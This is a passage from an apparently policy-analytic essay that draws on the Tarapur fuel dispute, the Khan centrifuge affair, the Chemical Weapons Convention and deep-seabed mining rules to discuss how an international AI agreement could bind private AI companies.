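The NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, had voted for an earlier Tarapur shipment in March 1979, when he praised Morarji Desai's government for turning away from nuclear weapons. By May 1980 Indira Gandhi was prime minister and would not rule out further "peaceful" nuclear experiments, so Ahearne changed his vote. India's fuel supply now depended on an American regulator's opinion of the Indian government, as well as on what India did with the fuel.

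India had some leverage because it held about 200 tons of fuel from earlier American deliveries and warned that it would consider itself free to reprocess this fuel if the supply stopped. Another commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, noted that reprocessing could yield more than a ton of plutonium and that India had not ruled out using it in explosives. He still opposed the shipments, arguing that if India were exempt from the new condition, other countries would soon ask for the same treatment.

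President Carter disagreed and authorised both shipments on 19 June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that he wanted to avoid a claim that the United States had broken the agreement and so released India from its own obligations. He also had the recent Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in mind and wanted better relations with India. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The authorisation stood because both chambers had to object to block it.

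### The French replacement

That narrow victory did not restore a dependable supply. In September 1981 Edlow applied to ship about 20 more tons. By then the requirement for full-scope safeguards clearly applied, and India still refused to accept them.

In 1982 the governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. The United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America* records that the United States and India amended the 1963 agreement on 30 November 1982. India needed American consent because it had promised to use only American fuel. France could enrich uranium itself, was outside the NPT until 1992 and did not then insist on full-scope safeguards. Edlow's application remained open until December 1986, when Peterson (1986), an NRC official, told the company that the application had been denied. The State Department had concluded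 that the law did not allow it to recommend approval.

The NRC approved a fuel shipment to Tarapur in 1979, and Carter authorised two more in 1980. Some Indian accounts simplify this history. Chellaney (2010), for example, writes in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* that the United States left Tarapur "high and dry" in the mid-1970s. His claim that the agreement now in force, from 2008, still allows the United States to suspend fuel supplies is better supported. Congress had to exempt India from some of the Atomic Energy Act's requirements to allow that agreement.

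The American promise to supply fuel for Tarapur failed even though conditions were unusually favourable. The United States had put the promise in writing and controlled the uranium, the President wanted to deliver it, and the private exporter kept applying for export licences. India kept its reactors supplied only because another country was willing to provide the fuel.

### What India's position outside the NPT changes

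India was not a member of the NPT and could not claim anything under Article IV, so the Tarapur case cannot show whether a supplier breaches the treaty when it cuts off a member. Nor does it show that a member would also have been cut off. Article III already requires non-nuclear-weapon members to accept full-scope safeguards, so a member in good standing would have met the safeguards requirement that India did not meet.

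In the 1978 Act, Congress strengthened the general nonproliferation bargain by going back on a US agreement with India. The Act's defenders can fairly say that Congress asked India only for what NPT members had already given. Letting India keep its fuel on easier terms would have made staying outside the treaty look like the better deal. India could answer, just as fairly, that the United States had agreed to those easier terms in 1963 and had no right to add to them on its own.

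NPT membership does not protect a buyer from every later condition. Kerr and Nikitin describe a 2010 law, aimed at Iran, that bars nuclear export licences for a country if even one of its companies is under sanctions for certain weapons-related dealings with Iran, unless the President waives the bar. A 2019 law adds an obstacle to new section 123 agreements with governments that have not put into effect an Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that the NPT does not require. That law exempts governments that already had a section 123 agreement in June 2019, but India got no such exemption in 1978.

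### Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

Export control failed in the opposite way in the Netherlands, where sensitive technology leaked out through a private firm. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked from 1972 to 1975 at FDO in Amsterdam, the main subcontractor to the Dutch centrifuge programme, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. Urenco's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, can make fuel for a power station or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb.

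Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) quotes a Dutch government working group's 1979 conclusion that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. This probably included how to make the 4M, then a very advanced model. The version of the group's report that parliament received did not mention the 4M, and ministers released the original only in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

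Pakistan also needed parts. A US diplomatic cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair* identifies Van Doorne Transmissie, a company in Tilburg, as the supplier in 1976 of 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges. The Dutch government's report to parliament had mentioned the tubes but not the company, which a law student named in an article in a university newspaper.

Dawn reported that Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, later said he had heard that year that Khan was stealing secrets. Lubbers said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him, though he had an interest in moving some of the blame to Washington. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain, their partner in Urenco, about the breach (Hansard, 1980). A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence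 to four years in prison for writing to a former colleague to ask for details of centrifuge parts, but an appeal court acquitted him on a technicality. In February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*.

As with Hempel's heavy water, the state would be responsible only for what its officials failed to do once they knew. Frontier AI companies also rely on contractors and foreign staff. A theft from one of them could cause harm sooner, because a thief with a copy of a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run it, while Pakistan had to find the tubes and build the machines.

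### Resolution 1540

Two months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that bar non-state actors, a term that covers companies as well as terrorist groups, from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure sensitive materials and control their export. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so the resolution applies to India and Pakistan although neither has joined the NPT. The resolution places no duty on companies themselves. Each government chooses its own statutes and penalties and reports to a Council committee.

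By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had filed a first report, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, counted 157 that had named a national contact point. These figures are weak evidence of enforcement, because a government can describe its export law to the committee without having customs officers who could recognise a centrifuge part. In a statement published by the UN, the committee's chair told the Council in November 2025 that states had made significant progress but that full implementation remained a long-term task. The next full review is due by December 2027.

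The Security Council could impose similar duties on states to control AI companies if its permanent members agreed. Those duties could support the restraints in an AI bargain, such as preventing the theft of dangerous models. They would not help a recipient state obtain anything, because Resolution 1540 requires governments to restrain private actors but does not oblige anyone to supply peaceful technology.

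### When the law changes after the promise

Suppose the United States guarantees a recipient state, by treaty, ten years of access to an American company's model, and the company is willing to supply it. In the fourth year, Congress forbids such exports to any country that has not opened all its data centres to inspectors. The recipient had agreed to inspections only at the centres that use the American model. In American courts a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty, so the company would have to cut the recipient off or break the law. If it cut the recipient off, the recipient would still have a legal claim under the guarantee but could no longer use the model.

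American reactor companies had a similar experience with China. The United States and China reached a section 123 agreement in 1985, but Congress barred licences until the President had certified that China would use the exports peacefully and had reported on China's non-proliferation policies. Congress suspended nuclear cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Kerr and Nikitin report that the agreement could not take practical effect until March 1998.

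A recipient state could ask the United States to exempt existing agreements from new conditions, as the 2019 law did, but a later Congress could remove the exemption. A reserve would be more dependable. Gilinsky estimated that India had enough fuel in May 1980 to run Tarapur until the beginning of 1983, which gave it time to find another supplier. A state that reaches a model through an API has no such reserve, as Claude's foreign users found in June 2026. For that, it would need a copy of the model on its own computers, which a company willing to sell access might well refuse to provide.

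## Chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Resolution 1540 left each government to write its own rules for private firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is much more detailed. It bans chemical weapons. Because ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients, it also specifies which plants a government must report and how inspectors may check them. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has 193 member states.

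Like the NPT's safeguards, these rules reach a private factory only where its government has passed a law to apply them and enforces it.

### The three schedules

The negotiators sorted the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. They considered how toxic each chemical was, whether it had been used in war and how useful it was commercially, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

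Schedule 1 lists toxic chemicals with "little or no peaceful purpose" (UN Institute for Disarmament Research [UNIDIR], 2026), including sarin, VX and ricin. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for research, medicine or testing its defences. Schedule 2 chemicals have some small-scale commercial uses. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used in inks and dyes and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Schedule 3 chemicals are widely used in industry. One of them, phosgene, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it in bulk to make plastics.

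A fourth category covers plants that make organic chemicals not on any of the lists, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. A government must declare such a site if it produced more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

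### Declarations and inspections

Every member state must set up a national authority, which collects reports from companies and compiles the country's declaration. Britain's authority contacts about 350 organisations a year. By law, they must supply the information and admit OPCW inspectors, and anyone needs a licence to make or keep the most toxic chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Plans for the coming year are due 90 days before it starts for Schedule 1 chemicals and 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3, according to the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

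By the end of March 2026, 90 states had declared relevant activities for 2024, and another 11 had reported that they had none, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Twenty-one of the 90 had missed the deadline, and Kuwait filed almost a year late. Companies cannot file with the OPCW themselves, so a company that reports to its government on time cannot prevent a late declaration.

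Governments have declared several thousand sites. The OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026), so many plants go years without a visit. Inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and shows no sign of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They must give at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for up to four days. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, they give five days' notice and normally stay one day. Inspectors therefore spend much more time per visit on the most dangerous chemicals, as the staffing figures in the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (2025) show.

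| Type of plant | Inspections in 2025 | Average inspector-days per inspection in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 | 8 |

Member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India (2025) told the other members that they should see 241 as a return to the normal number before the pandemic. The Director-General warned in March that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from meeting even the 2026 target. When the members adopted the budget, 32 of them were behind with their contributions, according to the OPCW (2025).

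A member that suspects cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member state. No member requested one in 2024.

### The duty to pass a law

Article VI requires each state to make sure that people on its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Article VII requires it to adopt the necessary laws, including criminal penalties, and to tell the OPCW what it has done. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a London group that helps governments draft such laws, concludes that states must regulate and oversee activities involving these chemicals. This is more demanding than the general duty of due diligence, because a government that has passed no law is in breach even if no company has misused a chemical.

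Many governments are in breach by that standard. According to the OPCW (2026), 131 of the 193 members reported laws covering all the basic measures in March 2026. Another 36 had only some of them, and 26 had either passed nothing or sent no information. Almost 29 years after the Convention took effect, nearly a third of its members could not show that they had fully bound their own companies. The OPCW has no power to write a country's statute, but it can offer help. It invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands to The Hague in July 2025, and the islands adopted their law that September.

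The gap matters less than it may appear, because states without a full law often have little chemical industry. An AI agreement could likewise work without perfect laws everywhere, as long as the few countries with frontier companies had them. But a chemical or AI company can move to a country with weak laws. Article VII requires a state to apply its criminal law to its citizens wherever they are, but the clause refers to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so an American company's plant abroad is mainly the responsibility of the country where it stands.

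### How manufacturers shaped the rules

American chemical companies helped draft the Convention while the Reagan and Bush administrations negotiated it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the larger producers, wanted reasonable burdens and protection for trade secrets. It tested the proposed system in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a fact sheet from the treaty's supporters preserved by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). "We helped write the provisions," the association said in a statement that appears in FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*. It accepted that its members would bear most of the new regulation.

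Under the Convention's annex on confidential information, the OPCW may ask only for the data it needs and must protect what it receives. During a visit, the host government can shield equipment unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors can still establish what a plant makes and roughly how much, but they don't need its recipe for making the product cheaply.

Opponents doubted that this would work. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) cited the US government's trial inspections as evidence that companies would lose secrets. It also warned that as many as 8,000 companies might have to file reports, and that most of them did not know it. Supporters' figure of about 140 covered the companies most likely to face routine inspections and detailed reporting, while the 8,000 included any company that might have to report at all. At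 a Senate hearing that April, owners of smaller businesses complained about the burden, while the manufacturers' association testified in favour of the convention. The large producers had negotiators and lawyers, and had been involved as the rules were developed.

Trade gave the producers another reason to support ratification. From April 2000, members could not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the Convention or buy from them. Anyone selling Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries had to obtain a certificate from the buyer's government about how the chemicals would be used. If the United States had stayed out, other countries would have applied these limits to American companies. The association's president, Fred Webber, warned in a letter in FAS's *Business backs the CWC* that the country stood to lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales".

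Webber was lobbying, and the threatened loss was only about one per cent of the $60 billion he gave as the industry's total exports. The loss would have been far more serious for companies that made the listed chemicals. Companies with factories in Europe would also face inspections there whether or not the United States joined, so staying out would have spared them only part of the burden. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the Convention took effect.

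### American exceptions

Even after ratifying the convention, the United States needed domestic law to bind its factories. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued the detailed reporting rules only at the end of 1999. Until then, the United States missed its deadlines for industry declarations while the OPCW was already inspecting plants in other countries.

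The act gives the government enforceable authority over companies. It is illegal to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection, or to delay or disrupt one, according to CounselStack's *22 U.S.C. § 6726*. Other sections provide for criminal and civil penalties and the loss of export privileges, according to the contents list in FAS's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation*. Congress addressed opponents' complaint about warrantless searches by requiring officials to obtain a warrant if a plant's owner does not consent to an inspection.

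But Congress allowed the President to refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States" after deciding that the inspection may threaten national security interests (national security section, published on govinfo). The Convention lets a government protect sensitive equipment during a visit, but it gives no general right to turn inspectors away and permits no reservations to its articles. A refusal would therefore put the United States in breach of the Convention even though the President and the plant's owner had obeyed American law.

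The President may also reject an individual inspector whose presence would put the country's security or "economic well-being" at risk, and no court may review the decision, according to another section on govinfo. This is a smaller departure from the Convention, which itself lets governments reject named inspectors. The Senate also made it a condition of ratification that no sample taken in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW has 29 approved laboratories in 24 countries for testing environmental samples so that it does not have to rely on the country under inspection, but it has to use American laboratories for samples from American plants.

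A home state can therefore impose strict rules on its companies and still keep the power to block inspections. An AI company with large military contracts would be an obvious candidate for such protection, and its owners might welcome it.

### Bond v. United States

Courts can also narrow an implementing law. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. In 2006 and 2007 she repeatedly spread two toxic chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. She had stolen one from her employer, a chemical company, and bought the other online. Haynes suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon under the implementing act, whose definition of the term seems to cover almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical.

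In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond, though the justices disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, said that the Convention creates obligations only for countries and has no force in American courts without an act of Congress. He then read the act narrowly, writing that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". Individual American states normally punish local assaults, and he would not assume that Congress had meant to take over that role unless it had clearly said so.

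Justice Antonin Scalia thought the act plainly covered what Bond had done and was unconstitutional for that reason. In his view, the power to make a treaty does not let Congress pass laws on subjects that the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states. Roberts avoided that question. If a later court adopted Scalia's view, an American president could sign a treaty promising to regulate something that Congress had no power to regulate.

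The risk is small for companies. The ruling left the reporting and inspection rules intact, and Congress has a separate power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which the prosecutors chose not to rely on in Bond's case. Selling access to AI models across the country and abroad is commerce of this kind. But if an AI agreement requires companies to do something unusual, such as reserving computing power for foreigners, Congress should state that duty explicitly in legislation, because an American judge might not read it into general language just because the treaty requires it.

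### Training courses instead of chemicals

The Convention also promises benefits. Article XI, its counterpart to Article IV of the NPT, calls for the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. In practice, the OPCW mostly provides training. In 2025 it held 37 courses and events on chemical safety and security under Article XI, for more than 700 participants. It also supports research projects, and last year it began arranging a transfer of laboratory equipment from Germany to Tunisia.

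Governments and the OPCW can provide these things without ordering manufacturers to do anything, such as sell chemicals to poorer members or lower their prices. The industry has been wary even of the training. ICCA, the global federation of chemical associations, argues that the Convention limits how far the OPCW may go in this work, and that some of its safety programmes could imply that the industry is fundamentally unsafe. Companies that accepted plant inspections had not agreed to a wider programme of assistance.

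### Inspecting data centres

Developers train frontier models in a small number of very large data centres, which are easier to find than several thousand chemical plants. A government could require operators to declare every data centre above a set amount of computing power, much as chemical companies declare plants above a set tonnage. It would have to revise the threshold more often than the chemical ones, since better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power.

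AI companies, like chemical manufacturers, have secrets that inspectors could expose. They might accept visits if they helped write the rules and if inspectors could learn how many chips had run, and for how long, without seeing the training methods. The inspecting body would also have to keep its files safe. Holding details of frontier models would make it a more attractive target for hackers than the OPCW, which blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between its October 2025 and March 2026 council sessions and stopped an advanced malware campaign.

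The comparison no longer holds once training is over. A tonne of phosgene is in one place at a time, so inspectors can compare the tank with the records and see whether any is missing. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original where it was, so an inspector who visited the data centre the next day would find nothing missing.

Remote access is also a problem for the trade limits. Customs officers can stop a drum of chemicals bound for a country outside the Convention, but they can't stop a customer there from using a model over the internet. Trade restrictions could still put pressure on a company's home state, and proposals to certify home states for AI rely on that, but somebody would have to check who the customers were. The OPCW has begun to help chemical sellers do this. In February 2025 a workshop in Nairobi agreed draft "Know Your Customer" guidelines, intended mainly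 for countries with limited resources and for smaller companies, to keep dangerous chemicals away from buyers with illicit purposes. These are only guidance, whereas an AI agreement would have to make such checks compulsory, and its inspectors would need to examine customer accounts as well as buildings.

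## Deep seabed mining: sponsoring states and private contractors

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to companies only through their governments. The rules for mining the deep seabed also require a contract between the company and an international body, and they promise the rest of the world a share of the proceeds. These rules are part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took effect in November 1994. The convention has 172 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (1982), but the United States has never joined.

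The mining rules apply to the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the Convention calls the Area. Companies mostly want its nodules, small lumps on the Pacific floor that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the Convention these minerals are the "common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority, to which all parties to the Convention belong, manages them on everyone's behalf.

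### A sponsor and a contract

| Provision | Duty | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 139 | Ensure that companies of the state's nationality, or under the control of its nationals, follow the mining rules | States |
| Article 140 | Run mining for the benefit of mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing states, and share the proceeds fairly | The Authority |
| Article 153 | Mine only with a sponsor and under the Authority's control; help the Authority to enforce the rules | Companies and states |
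| Annex III, Article 4 | Ensure, through national law, that a sponsored company keeps to its contract and the Convention | The sponsoring state |
| Annex III, Article 22 | Pay for the actual damage that its own wrongful acts cause | The company or the Authority |

A company first needs a certificate of sponsorship from the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. No state has to sponsor a company. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained that the purpose of sponsorship is to make companies comply with a treaty that binds only states.

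The sponsored company then signs a contract with the Authority. The contract gives the company direct obligations that its home government cannot waive. The company or the Authority can take a dispute to the Chamber, and every party to the Convention must enforce the Chamber's decisions as it would those of its own highest court. The World Health Organization also makes contracts with vaccine companies, but it does not require a state to sponsor them.

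The Chamber decided that sponsors' duties cover lifting minerals from the seabed, removing the water from them and dumping the waste at sea, but not shipping the minerals to land or extracting the metals there. An AI agreement would also need to specify which activities a sponsor's duties cover. If they covered only the training of models, a sponsor would have no duty over how the company later sold them.

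### What the Chamber decided in 2011

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, prompted the Chamber's opinion. It wanted to sponsor a mining company because it lacked the money and technology to mine by itself. According to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) *Written Statement* to the Chamber, Nauru worried that damage from mining could cost more than it could pay. The Authority's council therefore asked the Chamber what a sponsor must do and what it might owe.

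The Chamber answered unanimously that a sponsor's main duty is due diligence in making the company comply. The standard rises with the risk, so it is higher for commercial mining than for exploration, and it can also rise as scientists learn more about the harm. The sponsor must have laws and regulations, and officials who enforce them, for as long as the company has its contract.

ITLOS also lists duties that the sponsor must meet itself, such as applying the precautionary approach, helping the Authority supervise mining, and making sure that people harmed by pollution can seek compensation in its courts. Having good laws does not excuse a sponsor that neglects these duties.

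Otherwise, a sponsoring state is not liable for what the company does if it has adequate laws and enforces them properly. Suppose a company causes $500 million of damage and can pay only $100 million. If the sponsor met that standard, it owes nothing, and the remaining $400 million goes unpaid. If it had no such laws, it owes the $400 million, but only if the claimant can prove that this failure led to the damage.

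Some governments had argued that the sponsor should cover whatever the company could not. The Chamber disagreed, and found that general international law did not fill the gap either. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. The gap could easily be large. The Metals Company, which hopes to be the first to mine nodules commercially, had about $123 million in cash and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to its *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

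The Chamber held developing countries to the same standard of due diligence as other states, even though Nauru had asked for help with this problem. It reasoned that if poor countries could supervise less strictly, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries there and obtain sponsors "of convenience". But it accepted that the precautionary approach may require more of states with greater scientific and technical capability.

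A sponsoring state cannot fulfill its duty merely by signing an agreement with the company. The Chamber pointed out that outsiders could not enforce such an agreement and might never see it. Anthropic's June 2026 settlement with the US Commerce Department would have both problems.

Under rules like these, if an AI company skipped a safety test, its home state would have to show that it had required the test and checked whether the company ran it. If the company failed to provide promised computing power, the home state would owe nothing if it showed the same diligence, and the recipient could claim only against the company.

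### Outer space: responsibility for private activity

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires more of states than the seabed regime does. Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. The appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise the activities of private entities there. The treaty has no equivalent of the seabed rule that exempts a sponsoring state from liability if it has adequate laws.

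The wording was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. States agreed to allow companies as long as a government took responsibility for each one. This added little burden at the time because governments did nearly all the launching themselves.

Lawyers still disagree about how much responsibility Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty places on governments. Some read it as making a private operator's conduct the state's own, which would reverse the usual rule on attribution. Others think the state is responsible only if it fails to authorise or supervise the operator properly. Compensation is covered separately by Article VII and, in more detail, by the 1972 Liability Convention. A state that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the launch site must compensate for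 damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. The best-known claim, over a Soviet satellite that crashed in northern Canada in 1978, did not test how the rules apply to private operators because the satellite belonged to the government.

The United States requires launch companies to carry insurance, partly because it may have to pay for their accidents. An AI agreement with a rule like Article VI might encourage similar precautions. On the broader reading, the rule would also put the home state in breach whenever its company failed to deliver what the agreement promised. Recipient states would want that reading, but home states are unlikely to accept it for an industry that is already private.

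### The technology clause that governments removed

The Convention's negotiators wanted developing countries to be able to mine as well as receive money. They planned an international mining company, the Enterprise, which the Authority would run. An applicant for a nodule site must offer enough seabed for two mines, and the Authority reserves half for the Enterprise or developing countries. But the Enterprise would also need machines to collect nodules from several kilometres down, and private firms owned the designs.

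Annex III, Article 5, in the text published by IMOA, a Philippine maritime institute, was meant to solve this by requiring every company with a mining contract to promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asked. The company would be paid on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" and had to hand over only what it was legally entitled to transfer. The Enterprise could invoke the promise only if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. A similar promise covered developing countries planning to mine a reserved site.

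President Reagan refused to sign the Convention in 1982, partly because it required technology transfer. Most other industrial countries also held back from ratifying it. In 1994, when the Convention was about to take effect largely without them, governments negotiated a new agreement that rewrote the mining rules and stated that Article 5 "shall not apply".

Under the 1994 text in the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the Enterprise and developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot get it, the Authority may ask mining companies and their sponsoring states to help. This provision is about as firm as the NPT's promise to "facilitate" nuclear trade.

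Germany, Britain, Japan and most other industrial countries joined because of the change. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention. Developing countries therefore gave up the clause without getting the country that had objected most strongly to join. But they might well have gained nothing by keeping it, because the companies with the best equipment would have stayed outside and owed them no technology.

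AI developers would probably fight a duty to hand over their models even harder, because the Enterprise would still have had to build machines from the designs it received, while a recipient of model weights would not have to build any.

### Royalties that nobody has paid

With the technology clause gone, money is the main benefit left for most countries. Article 140 requires the Authority to share financial and other economic benefits fairly, and its council has to recommend rules for this. Nobody has yet mined the Area commercially, so the Authority has no such benefits to share.

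The Authority has issued contracts and rules for exploration, but as of May 2026 it had not finished its code for commercial mining, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Negotiators have discussed a royalty based on the value of the metals, perhaps with a lower rate while a new mine recovers its costs. They have also considered whether to divide the money among countries by formula or put it into a common fund. A high royalty could deter the first miners, while a low one might leave each country very little.

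A royalty is still easier to deliver than technology. The Authority can make payment a condition of the mining contract, so recipients would not depend on a company's willingness to train their engineers or repair their machines. But companies owe the royalty only if they mine under a contract with the Authority, and The Metals Company now hopes to mine without one.

### The Metals Company applies to Washington

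Subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, obtained exploration contracts from the Authority for sites reserved for developing countries, with Nauru and Tonga as sponsors. The arrangement let two small states take part in an industry they could not have entered alone, but the foreign company controlled the money and the technology. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining code. The Authority missed the July 2023 deadline.

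In April 2025 the company's American subsidiary applied for permission under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a US law from 1980. President Trump had just ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which reviews such applications, to work faster. In January 2026 NOAA began accepting a single application for both an exploration licence and a commercial permit, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company filed a combined application for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from about 25,000, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

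The American route has been slower than the company hoped. In the spring, when NOAA found the application fully compliant, the company expected the process to end by March 2027. NOAA then received more than 1,600 public comments and on 3 November postponed its next decision to mid-December. NOAA will decide then only whether to certify the application, although Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) makes this sound like the final decision. Certification would mean that the company had the money and technical ability for its plan, and that the plan met the legal requirements. An environmental review and the permit decision would follow.

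By mid-November 2026, 19 months after first applying, The Metals Company still had no permit to mine. Its chief executive, Gerard Barron, said it could have one "by this time next year". The company plans to have its collection system ready for testing at sea in the last quarter of 2027.

NOAA officials have shown that they favour issuing commercial mining permits. Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, told a mining conference in Japan that the agency would issue its first within 12 months, according to Van Dyke in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. Van Dyke strongly supports the industry, but her account is consistent with the administration's public policy. The promise is awkward because NOAA, as the regulator, made it before completing the environmental review.

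American courts could still cause delay. In May NOAA certified the subsidiary's separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, claiming that the agency had withheld studies and other documents the public was entitled to see, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs. The suit concerns procedures under American law, so a win for the plaintiffs would not bring the company back under the Authority.

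### The dispute over who may give permission

The United States treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or sailing, and claims the right to license its own citizens and companies to do it. Barron calls NOAA's review a "transparent, rules-based process". The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied in 2025 that mining outside the Authority's system would violate international law. In July 2025 the Authority's council also asked for an inquiry into whether companies with exploration contracts were complying with them.

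The Authority's best argument against a country outside the Convention is that the common heritage principle has become part of general international law and so binds everyone, but the United States has long rejected this. The Chamber cannot rule on the question in a case against the United States without American consent. The Authority can penalise a company that breaks its exploration contract, but a company that expects to mine under an American permit has less reason to fear losing that contract.

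Countries that joined the Convention may have more influence, because the company still needs them. It wants to build a processing plant in Brownsville, Texas, but doubts that the plant will be ready for the first nodules, so it may use the plant of its partner PAMCO in Japan, which is a party to the Convention. Under Article 137, reproduced in IMOA's *Article 136*, states must not recognise rights to the Area's minerals acquired outside the Convention's rules. Japan might therefore have to explain why a plant on its territory was processing nodules that the company had no right to take under the Convention. If the company gets its Texas plant running, this pressure will disappear.

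Canada's obligations are less clear. Canada is a party to the Convention, and Article 139 extends to companies that its nationals effectively control, which might include an American subsidiary of a Canadian parent. But the Chamber read Article 139 as a duty of sponsoring states, and Canada has not sponsored this mining. A parent company's home state may therefore avoid responsibility by never issuing the required sponsorship certificate.

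### How an AI company could leave

The drafters of an AI agreement would face the same problem if one capable state stayed out. A company that disliked its home state's rules could open a subsidiary in the state outside the agreement, train its next model there and sell access over the internet. Even if the home state had excellent laws and enforced them diligently, it would have little hold over a subsidiary it had not licensed. The recipient states would already have accepted limits on their own AI development, but the company would no longer owe them anything new.

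An AI company could move to a country outside the agreement more quickly than a miner could. The nodules are in a known place, and The Metals Company needs ships and a processing plant to use them. An AI company can copy its weights to a data centre abroad within hours if its government's export controls do not stop it. It would still need chips, electricity, money and staff to train a better model, so not every such country would be a realistic choice.

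The Chamber worried that companies would seek out weak states with light regulation. The Metals Company went from small sponsoring states to the most powerful country outside the Convention, which could offer political support and possibly public finance. Two US agencies are considering whether to fund the company's Texas plant. An AI company would have similar reasons to choose a rich country with plenty of computing power, and most of the leading companies are already in one. If the United States stayed out of an AI agreement, those companies could avoid the agreement's rules without moving.

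If the United States did join, recipient states would still need protection against a company that later moved away. They could ask for some of the computing power or money before accepting the limits in full. The company's contract could also require it to keep supplying existing users for several years after it moved, and to leave a deposit with an independent bank to pay for a replacement if it stopped.

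## Private military companies and the Montreux Document

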